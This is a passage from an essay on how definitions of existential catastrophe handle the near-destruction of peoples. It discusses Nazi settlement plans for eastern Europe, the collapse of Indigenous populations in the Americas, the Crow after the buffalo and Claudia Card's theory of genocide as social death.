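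Under this programme, a people could disappear with relatively few deaths. Himmler (1940) had sketched the general method a year earlier in *Himmler on the Treatment of Ethnic Groups and Jews in the East*, advising Hitler to divide the population "into as many parts and splinters as possible". He wanted their children to have four years of school, in which they would learn to write their names, count to 500 and obey Germans. By Bostrom's test, which includes leaving a group irreversibly crippled, this would have been terminal for the Poles or the Czechs even if most of them had lived.

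### What the Germans did

In occupied Poland, according to Heinemann and colleagues, the Germans drove about 800,000 non-Jewish Poles from their homes, took about 1.7 million people to Germany as forced labourers, and abducted 20,000 to 50,000 children to raise as Germans. Around Zamość, where the Germans tested the settlement plan in 1942 and 1943, they expelled some 50,000 Poles and murdered about 8,000, by Isabel Heinemann's figures.

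Estimates of the death toll depend heavily on whom one counts. The figure for Soviet prisoners of war is among the firmer ones. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* puts it at around 3.3 million of the roughly 5.7 million whom the Germans captured. About two million had died by February 1942.

The museum estimates that the Germans and their collaborators murdered around 1.8 million non-Jewish Poles. *World War II Casualties of Poland* cites a figure of 2.77 million from Poland's Institute of National Remembrance, which is probably higher because it covers deaths under the occupation more generally. On either estimate, the Germans killed about a tenth of the ethnic Poles, while the planners had wanted to get rid of at least eight in ten.

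Soviet civilian deaths are the hardest to count, and the museum's page has no total for them. Another set of the museum's estimates, reproduced by the Jewish Virtual Library, gives around seven million, including 1.3 million Jews and 5.7 million others. Kay counts only deliberate mass killing. *Victims of Nazi Germany* gives his figures as at least two million town dwellers who died from the hunger policy and about a million villagers killed by the Germans in anti-partisan operations. The Russian Academy of Sciences reached 13.7 million by including Jews, forced labourers who died in Germany, and everyone who died of famine and disease under the occupation. Military Wiki quotes a Russian government figure of 26.6 million for total Soviet losses, including soldiers. Not all of these people were Slavs, and the Germans did not kill all of them for being Slavs.

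### How great was the threat in 1941?

Poles, Ukrainians, Belarusians, Czechs and Russians all still exist as peoples, although the Germans killed enormous numbers of them. Someone who considers only outcomes will conclude that nothing terminal happened.

A risk, by contrast, depends on what people could know beforehand. Bostrom's example is the first atomic test, which some physicists had worried might ignite the atmosphere. We now know this was impossible, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because there was some probability of disaster given what was known at the time. By the same rule, the Poles faced a local terminal risk in 1941. That risk was far better founded, because German officials were planning the disaster.

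We can roughly estimate the danger. The day after the invasion, the American Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told President Roosevelt that his army staff expected Germany to need between one and three months to beat the Soviet Union. A cautious observer might have given Germany an even chance of winning, and a victorious Germany an even chance of carrying out something like the plan of November 1941. On those assumptions, the Poles had about a one-in-four chance of ceasing to exist as a people in their own country. These numbers are illustrative, but it is hard to find reasonable ones that make the danger small.

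The chance that the Germans would have gone through with it is the more debatable of the two. Kamissek argues that they never had a fixed master plan and improvised increasingly brutal measures. They were also short of settlers. Meyer needed 4.8 million and had 5.6 million on paper, but he reached that figure by including people from the Baltic nations and the Gorals of the Polish mountains. Some of the planners also had limits. In his 1940 memorandum, Himmler rejected the physical extermination of a people as un-German. Wetzel wrote in 1942 that Germany could not simply liquidate the Poles like the Jews, partly because neighbouring peoples would conclude that they were next.

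But Himmler dropped his objection to extermination within about a year. Kamissek himself notes that the Germans had first intended to deport the Jews, and that they turned to murder on the spot as successive deportation schemes failed. Moving six million people proved too difficult, and there is no reason to think that moving 31 million would have been easier or that failure would have made the SS less brutal. Wilhelm Hagen, a German doctor in Warsaw, lost his post after writing to Hitler in December 1942 to protest at a proposal he had heard for resettling 200,000 Poles, under which the authorities would treat 70,000 old people and small children as they had treated the Jews.

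Meyer said after the war that he had only drawn up theoretical plans for peacetime, and in 1948 American judges at Nuremberg acquitted him of war crimes and crimes against humanity. Isabel Heinemann rejects the view that the plan was a harmless utopia, because the SS had begun to carry it out and Meyer had gone to inspect the results.

"The evidence then available" also depends on who had it. Himmler and Wetzel had read the plans. A schoolteacher in Lublin had not read them but knew that the Germans had closed the universities, expelled families from the western provinces and shot tens of thousands of educated Poles. Officials in London and Washington knew less about the plans than any of them but more about the state of the war. Greaves accepts that any judgement based on evidence is relative to a particular observer and time. All of them could have seen a serious danger to the Polish people,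 though they would have estimated its probability differently.

Researchers on existential risk already treat the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as a near-disaster, even though nobody fired a nuclear weapon. To be consistent, they should treat the danger to the Poles in 1941 the same way. They can do so without changing their definition, because Bostrom's grid has a cell for terminal risks to a single people. The survival of the Slavic peoples does not prove that their existence was never at stake.

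### How long would a tyranny have to last?

Bostrom's ten-year Reich would have ended well before Meyer's 25 years had passed, but the Germans needed only about four years to murder most of Europe's Jews. Restrictive definitions exclude such a Reich but include a permanent world tyranny. One of Greaves's examples of an existential catastrophe is a totalitarian regime that uses advanced technology to take permanent control of the whole world, so that most people who live afterwards have bad lives.

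Greaves cites the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The Totalitarian Threat", from the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which asks why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century did not last. Nazi Germany lost a war. In the Soviet Union and China, the founders died and less committed successors eventually relaxed the system. Those successors could also see that freer countries were richer. Caplan reasoned that a regime might last indefinitely if every later leader stayed loyal to the original ideas and had no free countries to compare it with. Better surveillance, longer lives for rulers and genetic or psychological screening for obedience could reduce the risk from succession, and under a world government there would be no other countries left for comparison. He guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance of a totalitarian world government emerging within the next thousand years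 and then lasting a thousand years or more.

A victorious Germany in the 1940s would have met neither condition. Kamissek opens his article with Robert Harris's novel *Fatherland*, in which Germany has conquered Europe as far as the Urals and by 1964 is ruled by an elderly Hitler and in a cold war with a nuclear-armed United States. On Caplan's analysis, that Reich would have been vulnerable once Hitler died. It would have had to defeat America as well, or wait for technology that nobody then had, before its rule could plausibly become permanent.

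Ord calls the permanent version an "unrecoverable dystopia", and in *The Precipice* he describes three ways it could arise. People might want such a world because they are mistaken about what is good. Competition or bad institutions might trap people in a world that nobody wants. Or a small group might want it and impose it on everyone else, which is how a Nazi world empire would have come about.

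The philosopher William MacAskill puts more weight on values than on regimes. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he points out that Confucian ideas, once the Han emperors had adopted them, shaped Chinese government for some two thousand years while dynasties rose and fell. He also argues that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable, and that a world with modern technology might have kept it. If he is right, ten years is a less comforting limit than Bostrom makes it sound. Had the Reich fallen in 1951, after killing or silencing its opponents and educating a generation, the Europe that came after might still have taken racial hierarchy for granted. The actual defeat of Nazism did much to discredit such ideas, and other events might not have done so as quickly.

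A permanent tyranny would plainly be an existential catastrophe and a ten-year one would not, but the definitions are awkward for anything in between. The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity lasted that long, spent a thousand years under Nazi rule and then recovered completely, it would have lost a thousandth of its future. On the standard definition, that would not have been an existential catastrophe. Many people will take this as a sign that something is wrong with the definition. Its defenders can reply that nobody should expect a complete recovery after forty generations of indoctrination and selective killing. That seems right, but it means that the answer depends on what we predict would happen afterwards and hardly at all on how long the tyranny lasts. Thirty years of Nazi rule would have been enough to destroy the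 Poles as a people.

People living under a regime may also be unable to tell whether it will last. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world with the help of powerful AI and can never be overthrown. Only its inner circle knows this, so everyone else goes on organising resistance and reasonably hoping for freedom, perhaps for ever. It is equally possible to mistake a temporary regime for a lasting one. A few years before the Soviet Union collapsed, most Western experts still expected it to survive. Greaves notes that people living shortly after a takeover would naturally call it an existential catastrophe, and that if the regime then fell, a definition based on actual outcomes would imply that they had been wrong. Under such a definition, nobody could be sure whether a takeover was an existential catastrophe until humanity's future was over.

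It is easier to tell whether a people has been destroyed, at least when the killers succeed completely, because other people survive to check. Supporters of the inclusive definition rarely mention this practical advantage. But people have to act on risks long before anything is confirmed. In 1941, even a modest chance that a Nazi empire would be permanent was reason enough to stop it, and for most of those who fought, the certainty of what it would do in its first ten years was already enough.

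### Did the war settle humanity's fate?

The atomic bomb, which the Allies began to build because they feared Germany would build one, is the obvious objection to Bostrom's claim that the war did not determine our long-term fate.

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to Roosevelt, written largely by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, warning that a new type of extremely powerful bomb was conceivable and hinting at German interest. In March 1940 two refugees in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, calculated that a bomb would need far less uranium than anyone had supposed. They could think of no effective shelter against it, and told the British government that the best protection against a German bomb was to have one too.

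Germany never came close to building an atomic bomb. Its army gave up on a wartime bomb in 1942, and by the end of 1944 Allied investigators had found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little the German physicists had achieved. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, left the project when he learned that there was no German bomb to deter, but almost all his colleagues stayed. The first test took place in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. The Allies had started the project out of fear of Hitler, but that fear doesn't explain why they finished it.

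Even without the war, somebody would probably have built nuclear weapons, since physicists in several countries understood fission by 1939. Building them would almost certainly have taken longer, because the American project cost about two billion dollars and no peacetime government would have spent that on a speculative weapon. It is unclear whether the delay would have made the world safer. Several states might have built the bomb at about the same time, or governments at peace might have agreed to control it. The war did determine which country had the bomb first, and it left the United States and the Soviet Union facing each other across a divided Europe.

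The Cuban missile crisis grew out of that confrontation. President Kennedy, quoted by Greaves, put the chance of war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". The same post-war order produced the United Nations, the Genocide Convention and stable democracies in West Germany and Japan, which may have made a catastrophe less likely. These effects are hard to add up, but they are not small.

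In June 1945, before the first atomic test, a committee of scientists in Chicago under James Franck warned the American government that a surprise attack on Japan with the new weapon would set off a nuclear arms race. This warning weakens one defence of Bostrom, which is that almost anything may turn out to have shaped the far future. Greaves gives the example of helping someone across the road, which might change who gets born and so lead, a century later, to a permanent tyranny. The word "determine" would be useless if it covered every such effect, so Bostrom must mean effects that somebody could reasonably have predicted, and the arms race was one of them.

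The answer also depends on what one compares the war with. Without the war, humanity's long-term prospects might have been better or worse. A German victory is a clearer comparison. A Reich that held Europe to the Urals would have had the scientists, the uranium mines of Bohemia and enough time to build an atomic bomb. If there was a one per cent chance that such a state would have gone on to a lasting tyranny over the world, the Allied victory removed that much existential risk, and the Soviet soldiers who did most of the fighting against the German army changed humanity's prospects more than almost anyone before or since. Bostrom can still say that the war did not *determine* our fate, because humanity could yet flourish or destroy itself, but he has no evidence that the war left the odds of either unchanged.

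## The colonial destruction of Indigenous peoples in the Americas

Germany lost the war before it could replace the peoples of eastern Europe with settlers, but European settlers succeeded in colonizing the Americas. The Indigenous population fell by roughly 90% between 1492 and about 1600, and over the following centuries Europeans and their descendants took most of the land. Some Indigenous peoples disappeared, while others lost most of their members but still exist. Several writers from the surviving peoples say that the end of the world, which other people fear in the future, has already happened to them.

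### How large was the loss?

Nobody counted the people of the Americas before Europeans arrived, and epidemics often struck before Europeans could count them. Historians have to estimate the earlier population from tribute lists, baptism records, the reported sizes of armies and the remains of houses. The Dominican friar Bartolomé de las Casas reported four million people on Hispaniola, the island that Haiti and the Dominican Republic now share. Modern scholars' estimates that start from his report range from 60,000 to eight million.

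In *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying*, Koch, Brierley and colleagues (2019) collected 119 published regional estimates and added them up in every possible combination. Their central figure for the Americas in 1492 is 60.5 million people, and the middle half of their results lies between 44.8 and 78.2 million. Europe had 70 to 88 million people at the time. Older reviews often gave a figure of around 40 million for the Americas, while the anthropologist Henry Dobyns estimated 112 million. Koch and colleagues gave every earlier estimate the same weight, whatever its quality, so their figure summarizes earlier scholarship and is not new evidence of the population's size.

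The evidence for the population in 1600 is thinner. Koch and colleagues found only seven regional estimates, so they used the middle of five estimates for the whole hemisphere, about six million. That gives a fall of 54.5 million, or 90 per cent, though published estimates of the loss range from 40 per cent to more than 95. The 54.5 million, which they describe as deaths, is the difference between two populations a century apart. Nearly everyone alive in 1492 would have died by 1600 anyway, and some of the fall reflects children who were never born.

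The world had roughly half a billion people in 1500, so the fall came to about a tenth of humanity. The World's *Chris Brierley*, a page about the work of one of Koch's co-authors, calls it the largest mortality event in history relative to world population, but the Black Death may have killed a larger share. In *To understand pandemics, it is important to consider history's worst-case scenarios*, an extract from *The Precipice*, Ord accepts that deaths in the Americas may have reached as many as 10 per cent of the world's people, but he estimates that the Black Death killed 5 to 14 per cent in only six years.

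Disease caused most of the deaths. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox, measles or influenza, and a new disease of this kind typically kills about 30 per cent of a population. Koch and colleagues count at least eight major ones. If each killed 30 per cent of those who had survived the previous one, about 6 per cent of the original population would be left (0.7⁸ ≈ 0.06). This calculation assumes that every disease reached everybody and that the population never recovered between epidemics, but it shows how disease could account for nearly the whole loss.

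It would still be misleading to treat the epidemics as a natural disaster separate from the conquest. Koch and colleagues think the diseases were deadlier because of war, slavery, forced relocation, famine where too few people were well enough to farm, and a lack of anyone to nurse the sick. They report no evidence that genetic differences made the diseases deadlier.

The word "genocide" is awkward for the colonial destruction of Indigenous peoples as a whole, because genocide requires intent, and sixteenth-century Europeans did not plan most of the epidemics or understand how they spread. Some colonists and governments did set out to destroy particular peoples. In the 1850s, for example, California paid militias to hunt and kill Indigenous Californians. How much of the loss was deliberate matters a great deal for blame, but less under an inclusive definition that counts any destruction of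 a people, whatever the cause.

Bostrom's grid puts the annihilation of a people in the "local" row, a label that is hard to apply to a loss on this scale. Koch and colleagues calculate that vegetation grew back on about 56 million hectares of abandoned farmland, an area the size of France. By their estimate, this regrowth and its side effects explain around half or more of a fall in atmospheric carbon dioxide that slightly cooled the whole planet. Other researchers attribute more of the fall to natural changes in climate, and results from computer models conflict. If Koch and colleagues are right, the loss had global effects. The grid has no row between a single group and all of humankind, so the deaths of a tenth of humanity, spread across two continents, have to go in the same row as a recession in one country.

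### Peoples that ended and peoples that survived

Population estimates count individuals, so they do not show how many peoples ceased to exist. The Beothuk of Newfoundland are a fairly clear case of a people that did. Shanawdithit, the last of them known to the colonists, died in 1829.

How other peoples ended is less clear. In the 1530s French explorers described large Iroquoian towns along the St Lawrence River. By the early 1600s the towns were gone, and Koch and colleagues note that they disappeared before the first recorded smallpox epidemic in New England. Many of the inhabitants probably joined neighbouring peoples such as the Wendat and the Mohawk. If so, they ceased to exist as a separate people, although many of them survived and had descendants.

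In the Upper Xingu region of Brazil, where archaeologists have found the remains of a much larger society, only about 500 people were left when researchers first surveyed them in the 1950s. Their numbers have since grown several times over. The Quechua, Maya and Nahua peoples also suffered enormous losses and now number in the millions. Latin American censuses count nearly 60 million Indigenous people, and the United States and Canada add several million more, so the Americas may have about as many Indigenous inhabitants today as in 1492. (Censuses mostly rely on how people identify themselves, which changes over time.) But their share of the world's population has fallen from about one in eight to less than one in a hundred.

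### The ancestors' dystopia

The philosopher Kyle Whyte, who is Potawatomi, objects to stories about climate change in which a stable present gives way to a terrible future. His *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene* lists what readers of such stories are meant to dread, including collapsing ecosystems, economic crashes, forced relocation and the disintegration of cultures. He points out that colonialism has already put Indigenous peoples through all of these. In the nineteenth century the United States removed many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma, where the climate, plants and animals were different. Whyte quotes the botanist Robin Kimmerer, who sees today's warming as the second time others have forced her people to adapt to a change of climate.

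Whyte then asks how earlier generations would judge the present. The Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, used to change their political institutions with the seasons. They expected newcomers to become kin, and women held positions of leadership. Whyte thinks these ancestors would have been surprised when American settlers assumed the land was theirs and dismissed the women with insults. If someone had described a time when the United States controlled their descendants' affairs and most people living around the Great Lakes had never heard of the Anishinaabe, they would have taken it for a dystopian story. The settlers' ancestors, however, might have fantasised about such a world, and Whyte complains that well-meaning allies often refuse to admit they live in it.

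Whyte sums up the Anishinaabe condition as "dramatically curtailed collective agency". This is close to Bostrom's 2002 definition of an existential risk as one that could "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life. Apart from scale, the main difference is that Whyte doesn't call the loss permanent, and he has good reason not to. *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now* (Whyte 2016) describes Indigenous projects to restore native species, which aim less at saving a species in general than at renewing a community's ties with particular plants and animals. People who thought their loss was permanent would have little reason to do this.

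Whyte writes about climate change and says very little about existential risk research. But his argument shows that a community can survive what others imagine as the end of the world, and that a writer who puts every catastrophe in the future leaves out people who have already lived through one. He does not say whether human extinction would be worse than what the Anishinaabe suffered, or how to treat a danger that no people has yet experienced.

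### Whose world?

Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) criticise the research itself. In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, they examine popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophic risks and ecological apocalypse, and ask "whose world, exactly, is expected to end?" They argue that this writing treats the world white people built and benefit from as if it were the only one. They conclude that the literature is really about "securing white futures", and turn instead to visions of the future by Black and Indigenous writers and other people of colour.

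Mitchell and Chaudhury give the economist Robin Hanson as one example. In the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, he suggested that underground refuges could house foragers and small farmers, so that people who could live without industry would survive a global disaster. Mitchell and Chaudhury called this a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour. Hanson replies in *Bizarre Accusations* that he meant to hire the occupants, that he did not much care about their race, and that repopulating the planet with people of colour would be an odd way to promote whiteness.

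Hanson is right about the slavery charge, since nothing in his passage implies force. But his plan gives living foragers the job of restarting somebody else's society. He expects the survivors to begin with hunting and gathering, move on to farming when there are enough of them, and return to industry later. He doesn't consider that they might be content to remain hunter-gatherers.

The "whose world" argument is strongest against the standard definitions in this case. Under Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, a future in which everyone lived by hunting and small-scale farming forever would be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would have lost most of its potential. People whose ancestors lived well without industry, and then lost their land to an industrial state, may reasonably ask who decided that such a future would be a catastrophe. The extinction-only definition avoids this objection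 because it involves no judgement about which way of life ought to continue.

The claim about motives is much weaker. Showing that a whole literature exists to secure white futures would require evidence about why people write it, and a narrow idea of progress is not enough. Mitchell and Chaudhury's question also has a simple answer in the case of extinction. If all humans die, everybody's world ends, and so do the Black and Indigenous futures they want to defend.

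### What talk of the end of the world does

Political theorists have long worried that predicting the end of the world leads to authoritarian politics, because it makes debate seem pointless. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, argues that the effect depends on who makes the prediction. An oppressed group may have no way to improve its position while the existing order lasts. Imagining the end of that order helps its members see how deep the problem goes and hope for something else. For people with power, the same language hides their choices. Davidson cites European colonists whose beliefs about the last days made dispossessing Indigenous peoples seem necessary, though they could have chosen not to do it.

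Davidson also quotes the Indigenous theorist Nick Estes, who says that "Indigenous people are post-apocalyptic". Davidson reads this as partly a claim about the present, that the United States or Canada as listeners know it came after a catastrophe and that what they think of as normal life is its result.

In *The End of the World, for Whom*, an essay on climate justice, Hudson (2021) uses the same language. He says the world has already ended many times, citing Columbus's landing in the Caribbean, the Trail of Tears, the Holocaust, Hurricane Katrina and the murder of George Floyd. He adds that fear of a coming apocalypse reminds people "with broken worlds" how forgotten they are. This is effective as a protest, but it would not work as a definition, because the list runs from the destruction of peoples to the death of one man. An inclusive definition based on it would have the same problem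 with road deaths as the argument from Bostrom's grid.

Davidson's theory explains why people speak in this way and gives listeners a reason to be suspicious when billionaires talk about escaping to bunkers, but it cannot be used to determine whether a danger is real. Davidson goes too far in saying that even a prediction of human extinction from nuclear war refers only to "the end of a particular world". The person making the prediction speaks from a particular place, but the prediction is about the death of everyone, everywhere.

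### Two senses of "world"

A "world" in the phrase "the end of a world" is roughly what Davidson calls a limited whole of institutions, relations and assumptions. People can outlive such a world and describe how it ended, but nobody would be left to describe the end of humanity. Woodard (2025), in *Colonial Ends/Ends of Life*, takes up a similar distinction from Thomas Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, in which apocalypse is "the sense of an end" and extinction is "the end of sense". Nobody can experience being extinct, though people can experience going extinct or see another people's world end.

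The claim that "our world has already ended" therefore doesn't show that human extinction has happened before, or that it would be no worse than what has already happened. It is a mistake to confuse the end of a people's world with human extinction, although Woodard warns that treating extinction purely as a future event can also hide a slow process already under way.

The standard definitions cover more than extinction, so the distinction helps the restrictive side less than it appears to. In Ord's "unrecoverable dystopia", people are still alive but cannot escape the arrangements they live under, which is the end of a world in very nearly Whyte's sense. Someone who counts a permanent global tyranny as existential therefore cannot dismiss Whyte on the grounds that the Anishinaabe are still here, because the tyranny's victims would be too. The remaining differences are that the tyranny would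 cover all of humanity and would never end.

### Does survival mean that the loss was not terminal?

Under Bostrom's definition, a people can survive a terminal event. Torres objects that this makes "terminal" a kind of "endurable" with extra conditions. The main condition is that the damage is irreversible. Peoples who revive their languages and ceremonies, regain land and grow in number are reversing some of it. On that evidence, what happened to the Anishinaabe or the peoples of the Upper Xingu was not terminal for them, however close it came.

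Describing surviving peoples as extinct also does harm. Governments have often declared Indigenous peoples extinct when it suited them. In the 1950s the United States Congress adopted a policy called "termination", under which it stopped recognising more than a hundred tribes and ended the protection of much of their land. The Menominee of Wisconsin lost their recognition under this policy and did not regain it until 1973. In Tierra del Fuego, ranchers paid bounties for killing the Selk'nam, and for decades books described them as an extinct people. Their descendants disagreed, and in 2023 Chile recognised them by law as a living people. If an inclusive definition of existential catastrophe required a people to be gone, counting the destruction of the Selk'nam would have meant accepting the books' claim over that of the descendants.

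Larry Gross, an Anishinaabe scholar whom Whyte quotes, writes that Native Americans "have seen the end of their respective worlds" and also that they survived the apocalypse. Both can be true if the worlds that ended were societies and the peoples themselves survived, just as the Jewish people survived the end of Vilna's Yiddish-speaking society. But then an inclusive definition has to count the loss of a society as well as the loss of a people, which brings in many more events, including some that involved no killing.

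Hudson says that people whose ancestors lived through such endings know better than anyone how to face climate change. In *After the end of the world*, Chipato and Chandler (2023) distrust this kind of hope. They worry that scholars turn the survival of oppressed peoples into a resource for everybody else's future without addressing present violence. Hanson's refuge is an unusually literal example of using survival this way.

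Survival also raises a different problem for the restrictive side. Ord says that events like the loss in the Americas did not threaten humanity's long-term potential, but his evidence that societies recover comes from the bubonic plagues, which killed a quarter to a half of the people in a region. The Aztec and Inca states did not recover. By about 1850 the Americas again had as many people as in 1492, but most were descended from immigrants or enslaved people from other continents. If recovery is measured by total population, the Americas had recovered. By the same measure, the 4.8 million German settlers in Konrad Meyer's plan would have counted towards the recovery of eastern Europe.

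Ord could accept all this and still say that humanity as a whole kept most of its potential, which seems right. But the Americas are the best historical example for someone who thinks much of that potential lies in cultural variety. People there had lived almost entirely apart from the rest of humanity for more than ten thousand years and had developed farming, cities and writing independently. Their descendants kept a good deal of this, but the two hemispheres can't develop separately again.

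### A remark in brackets

A defender of the restrictive definition can point out that Bostrom did not overlook this. His only example of a people annihilated by genocide is "several Indian nations", and he called the outcome terminal for them. He named other kinds of risk but set them aside because his paper was about risks to all of humankind.

Critics complain that Bostrom mentions this destruction and then sets it aside. His remark is six words long and in brackets, and he never returns to it in the paper. Schuster and Woods, speaking to The Good Robot, object more generally that people in the field assume genocides matter less than extinction. A page or so after the remark, Bostrom says that people may find it hard to take existential risks seriously because "we have never yet witnessed such disasters". This is true if "we" means humanity. But some peoples have gone through the nearest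 thing to such a disaster, and Bostrom might have asked what they learned, since his paper is about how to prepare for a loss with no second chance.

The omission matters most in Bostrom's discussion of policy, where he writes that respect for national sovereignty is "not a legitimate excuse" for failing to act against a major existential risk. If the danger is real, it is hard to disagree, since one government should not be able to risk everyone's lives. But colonial powers also overrode the sovereignty of Indigenous nations in the name of civilisation and progress, and those nations have reason to ask who will decide that the danger is real and whose land or consent the remedy will require.

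## The Crow and the end of a way of life

The Crow were a nation of buffalo hunters on the northern Plains. Within a few years around 1880, commercial hunters killed off the northern herds, while the government confined the Crow to a reservation and stopped the raiding between tribes. Disease had already killed many of them, but no army tried to exterminate them. They had fought beside the United States against the Sioux and the Cheyenne, and more than ten thousand people belong to the Crow Tribe in Montana today. The Crow's loss around 1880 was mostly of a way of life, so the case comes close to isolating that loss from mass death.

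Plenty Coups, the last great chief of the Crow, dictated his life story to a white friend, Frank Linderman, four years before he died in 1932, according to Newspaper Rock's *Plenty Coups and Radical Hope* (2007). He talked freely about war and horse raids but would not talk about what happened after the buffalo disappeared. When the buffalo went away, he said, the hearts of his people "fell to the ground", and "after this nothing happened".

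### Acts that stopped being possible

In *Radical Hope*, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear (2006) took those last words literally. Plenty Coups lived for about fifty years after the buffalo disappeared, and he farmed, kept a shop and travelled to Washington. Lear asks what would have to be the case for his statement to be true. He sets aside the obvious explanation, that Plenty Coups was depressed, because it treats the statement as a symptom.

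In a review for The New York Review of Books, the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor explains why the "coup", a recognised kind of brave feat, mattered to the Crow. A warrior facing an enemy could plant a coup-stick in the ground, and from then on he had to hold that spot or die there. The Crow followed the herds, so their territory moved with them and they had to make their rivals acknowledge its boundary again and again. Planting the stick did this on the smallest possible scale.

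Pushing a stick into the ground counts as planting a coup-stick only if there are warriors, enemies who understand the gesture and a hunting ground to defend. A warrior who planted his stick and died had attempted something and failed. On the reservation, Lear argues, a man could not even fail, because nothing he did would count as an attempt. Lear illustrates the difference with a diner who orders a buffalo burger and is told that the last buffalo is dead. The diner has still tried to order, whereas in a future without restaurants nothing anybody did could count as ordering.

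Losing one practice would not stop things from happening, so the argument also needs the claim that the rest of Crow life depended on war and the hunt. The anthropologist Robert Lowie, who visited the Crow in the early twentieth century, reported that girls as well as boys were named after a famous man's exploits, that women danced wearing scalps, and that the Sun Dance was a prayer for revenge. Lear concludes that once nobody could be a warrior, the Crow had lost the concepts they would have used to tell the next part of their story. He calls this "the real loss of a point of view". Taylor adds that a violinist whose whole profession vanished could still be a good parent or a churchgoer, but a Crow father had little to teach his son except the skills of a warrior.

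A plainer reading is that something did happen, but Plenty Coups did not want to describe it to a man who had watched it. Museum of Dreams' *The Chickadee Dream* quotes more of the conversation, in which he goes on to tell Linderman "you know that part of my life as well as I do" and "you saw what happened to us". But Two Leggings, another Crow warrior, ended the life story he told to a different white man in almost the same way: "Nothing happened after that. We just lived." That makes Lear's reading more credible, at least for men who had been warriors.

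Joseph Medicine Crow's actions in the Second World War raise a harder objection. As an American soldier in Germany, he disarmed an enemy in hand-to-hand fighting and let him live, led a party under fire, and drove off about fifty horses belonging to SS officers. When he came home, the Crow elders decided that he had performed the coups required of a war chief. Lear had argued that no act could count as a coup once the wars between tribes were over. Lear could reply that the elders stretched an old concept to fit a new kind of war, but practices often survive in that way. An act that has become impossible in Lear's sense can become possible again while some people still remember the rules.

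### How the Crow went on

As a boy, Plenty Coups had gone into the wilderness to seek a vision, as young Crow men did. He dreamed of a chickadee, a small bird that the Crow respected as a sign of things to come. The dream foretold the end of the buffalo and contained advice to listen and learn from others, as the chickadee does. With the authority of this dream, Plenty Coups led the Crow into settled farming, encouraged the young to go to university, and took delegations to Washington to defend the tribe's land. Lear calls his attitude "radical hope", meaning hope for a good future that one doesn't yet have the concepts to describe.

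The Sioux leader Sitting Bull thought it dishonourable to cooperate with the government. Lear declines to choose between him and Plenty Coups. Taylor thinks Lear's own account favours Plenty Coups, who had no illusions about the Americans and allied with them because he saw no other way to keep the Crow's country. The results are mixed, since the Crow still have a reservation, but it covers only a little over two million of the more than thirty million acres that the United States had recognised as Crow land in 1851. Taylor also doubts that anyone can sustain such a hope without faith in something more definite, such as God or human resilience.

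Taylor goes too far in writing that the Crow survive but "their culture is gone". A few thousand people still speak Crow, and in 1941 the tribe took up the Sun Dance again after learning it from the Shoshone. Calling the whole culture dead repeats the mistake of the books that described the Selk'nam as extinct. The way of life organised around war and hunting did end, however, and that loss may still belong in Bostrom's "terminal" column, which includes leaving a group unable to live as its members would wish.

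### Social death

Taylor also says that genocide is not the issue in the Crow case, because so many of the people survived. *Genocide and Social Death*, by the philosopher Claudia Card (2003), gives reasons to disagree. Card asks what genocide adds to murder, rape, torture and deportation, which were already crimes and can happen to someone regardless of which people they belong to. Card's answer is that genocide also destroys "social vitality", the relationships with contemporaries, ancestors and descendants that give people an identity and make their choices meaningful. Card calls this loss social death, a term from the sociologist Orlando Patterson, who used it to describe slaves whose ties to parents and children nobody recognised.

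This explains why sterilising a group or taking away its children can be genocide even if nobody dies. It also makes the phrase "cultural genocide" redundant, because on Card's view every genocide destroys a culture. A scholar interviewed by Facing History & Ourselves, an educational organisation, likewise calls destroying a group's means of continuing "genocide, simply". *Social death and the loss of a 'world'*, a 2017 interview study, found that Card's idea helped describe what people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains of Sudan had lived through.

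The philosopher Laurence Thomas argued that the Holocaust, unlike American slavery, did not cut Jews off from their traditions, because Judaism survived. Card replies that a tradition that flourishes in New York does little for a survivor in Poland who has no family or congregation left to practise it with.

The obvious objection to Card's theory is that it makes the killing secondary. Card writes that even genocidal murders can be seen as "extreme means to the primary end of social death". German mobile killing squads shot entire villages without warning, and Card's claim that these villagers suffered a sudden social death just before their physical one is strained. For a child shot within an hour of the squad's arrival, any loss of community was surely a smaller harm than the loss of her life. Card's weaker claim, that social death is not always the lesser harm and can make dying worse,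 is more persuasive.

The theory may also cover too much. Slavery, banishment and illness can all cause social death, and in a later essay, *Genocide is social death* (2012), Card accepts that social death is "not necessarily genocide". For Card, it is genocide only if somebody is culpable and the group contributes significantly to its members' identity. But nobody has to aim at the destruction, as long as it was reasonably foreseeable. *Feminist Perspectives on Global Warming, Genocide, and Card's Theory of Evil* (2009) applies this to Alaskan villages whose residents have to move because of erosion and melting ice, and argues that failing to help them keep their identities could be genocidal. By the same standard, the treatment of the Crow was almost certainly genocidal, since American officials banned ceremonies and sent children away to boarding schools to end their old way of life.

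Such breadth matters less in a definition of catastrophe than in a criminal law. But supporters of an inclusive definition would still have to decide how complete a social death must be to count, and Card's theory provides no threshold.

### How states took culture out of the law

Governments argued over a similar question in the 1940s. In its 1946 resolution *The Crime of Genocide*, the UN General Assembly called for a treaty and gave as one reason that genocide causes "great losses to humanity" in cultural contributions. Of the three experts who then prepared a draft, only Lemkin wanted it to cover cultural genocide, according to Carstens (2026) in *Cultural Genocide's Surrogates*. The draft nonetheless listed the destruction of monuments and books, bans on a group's language, the exile of its writers, teachers and clergy, and the forced transfer of its children. France objected in 1947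 that including cultural genocide would invite interference in states' domestic affairs, as William Schabas recounts in *Nuremberg and the Drafting of the Genocide Convention*.

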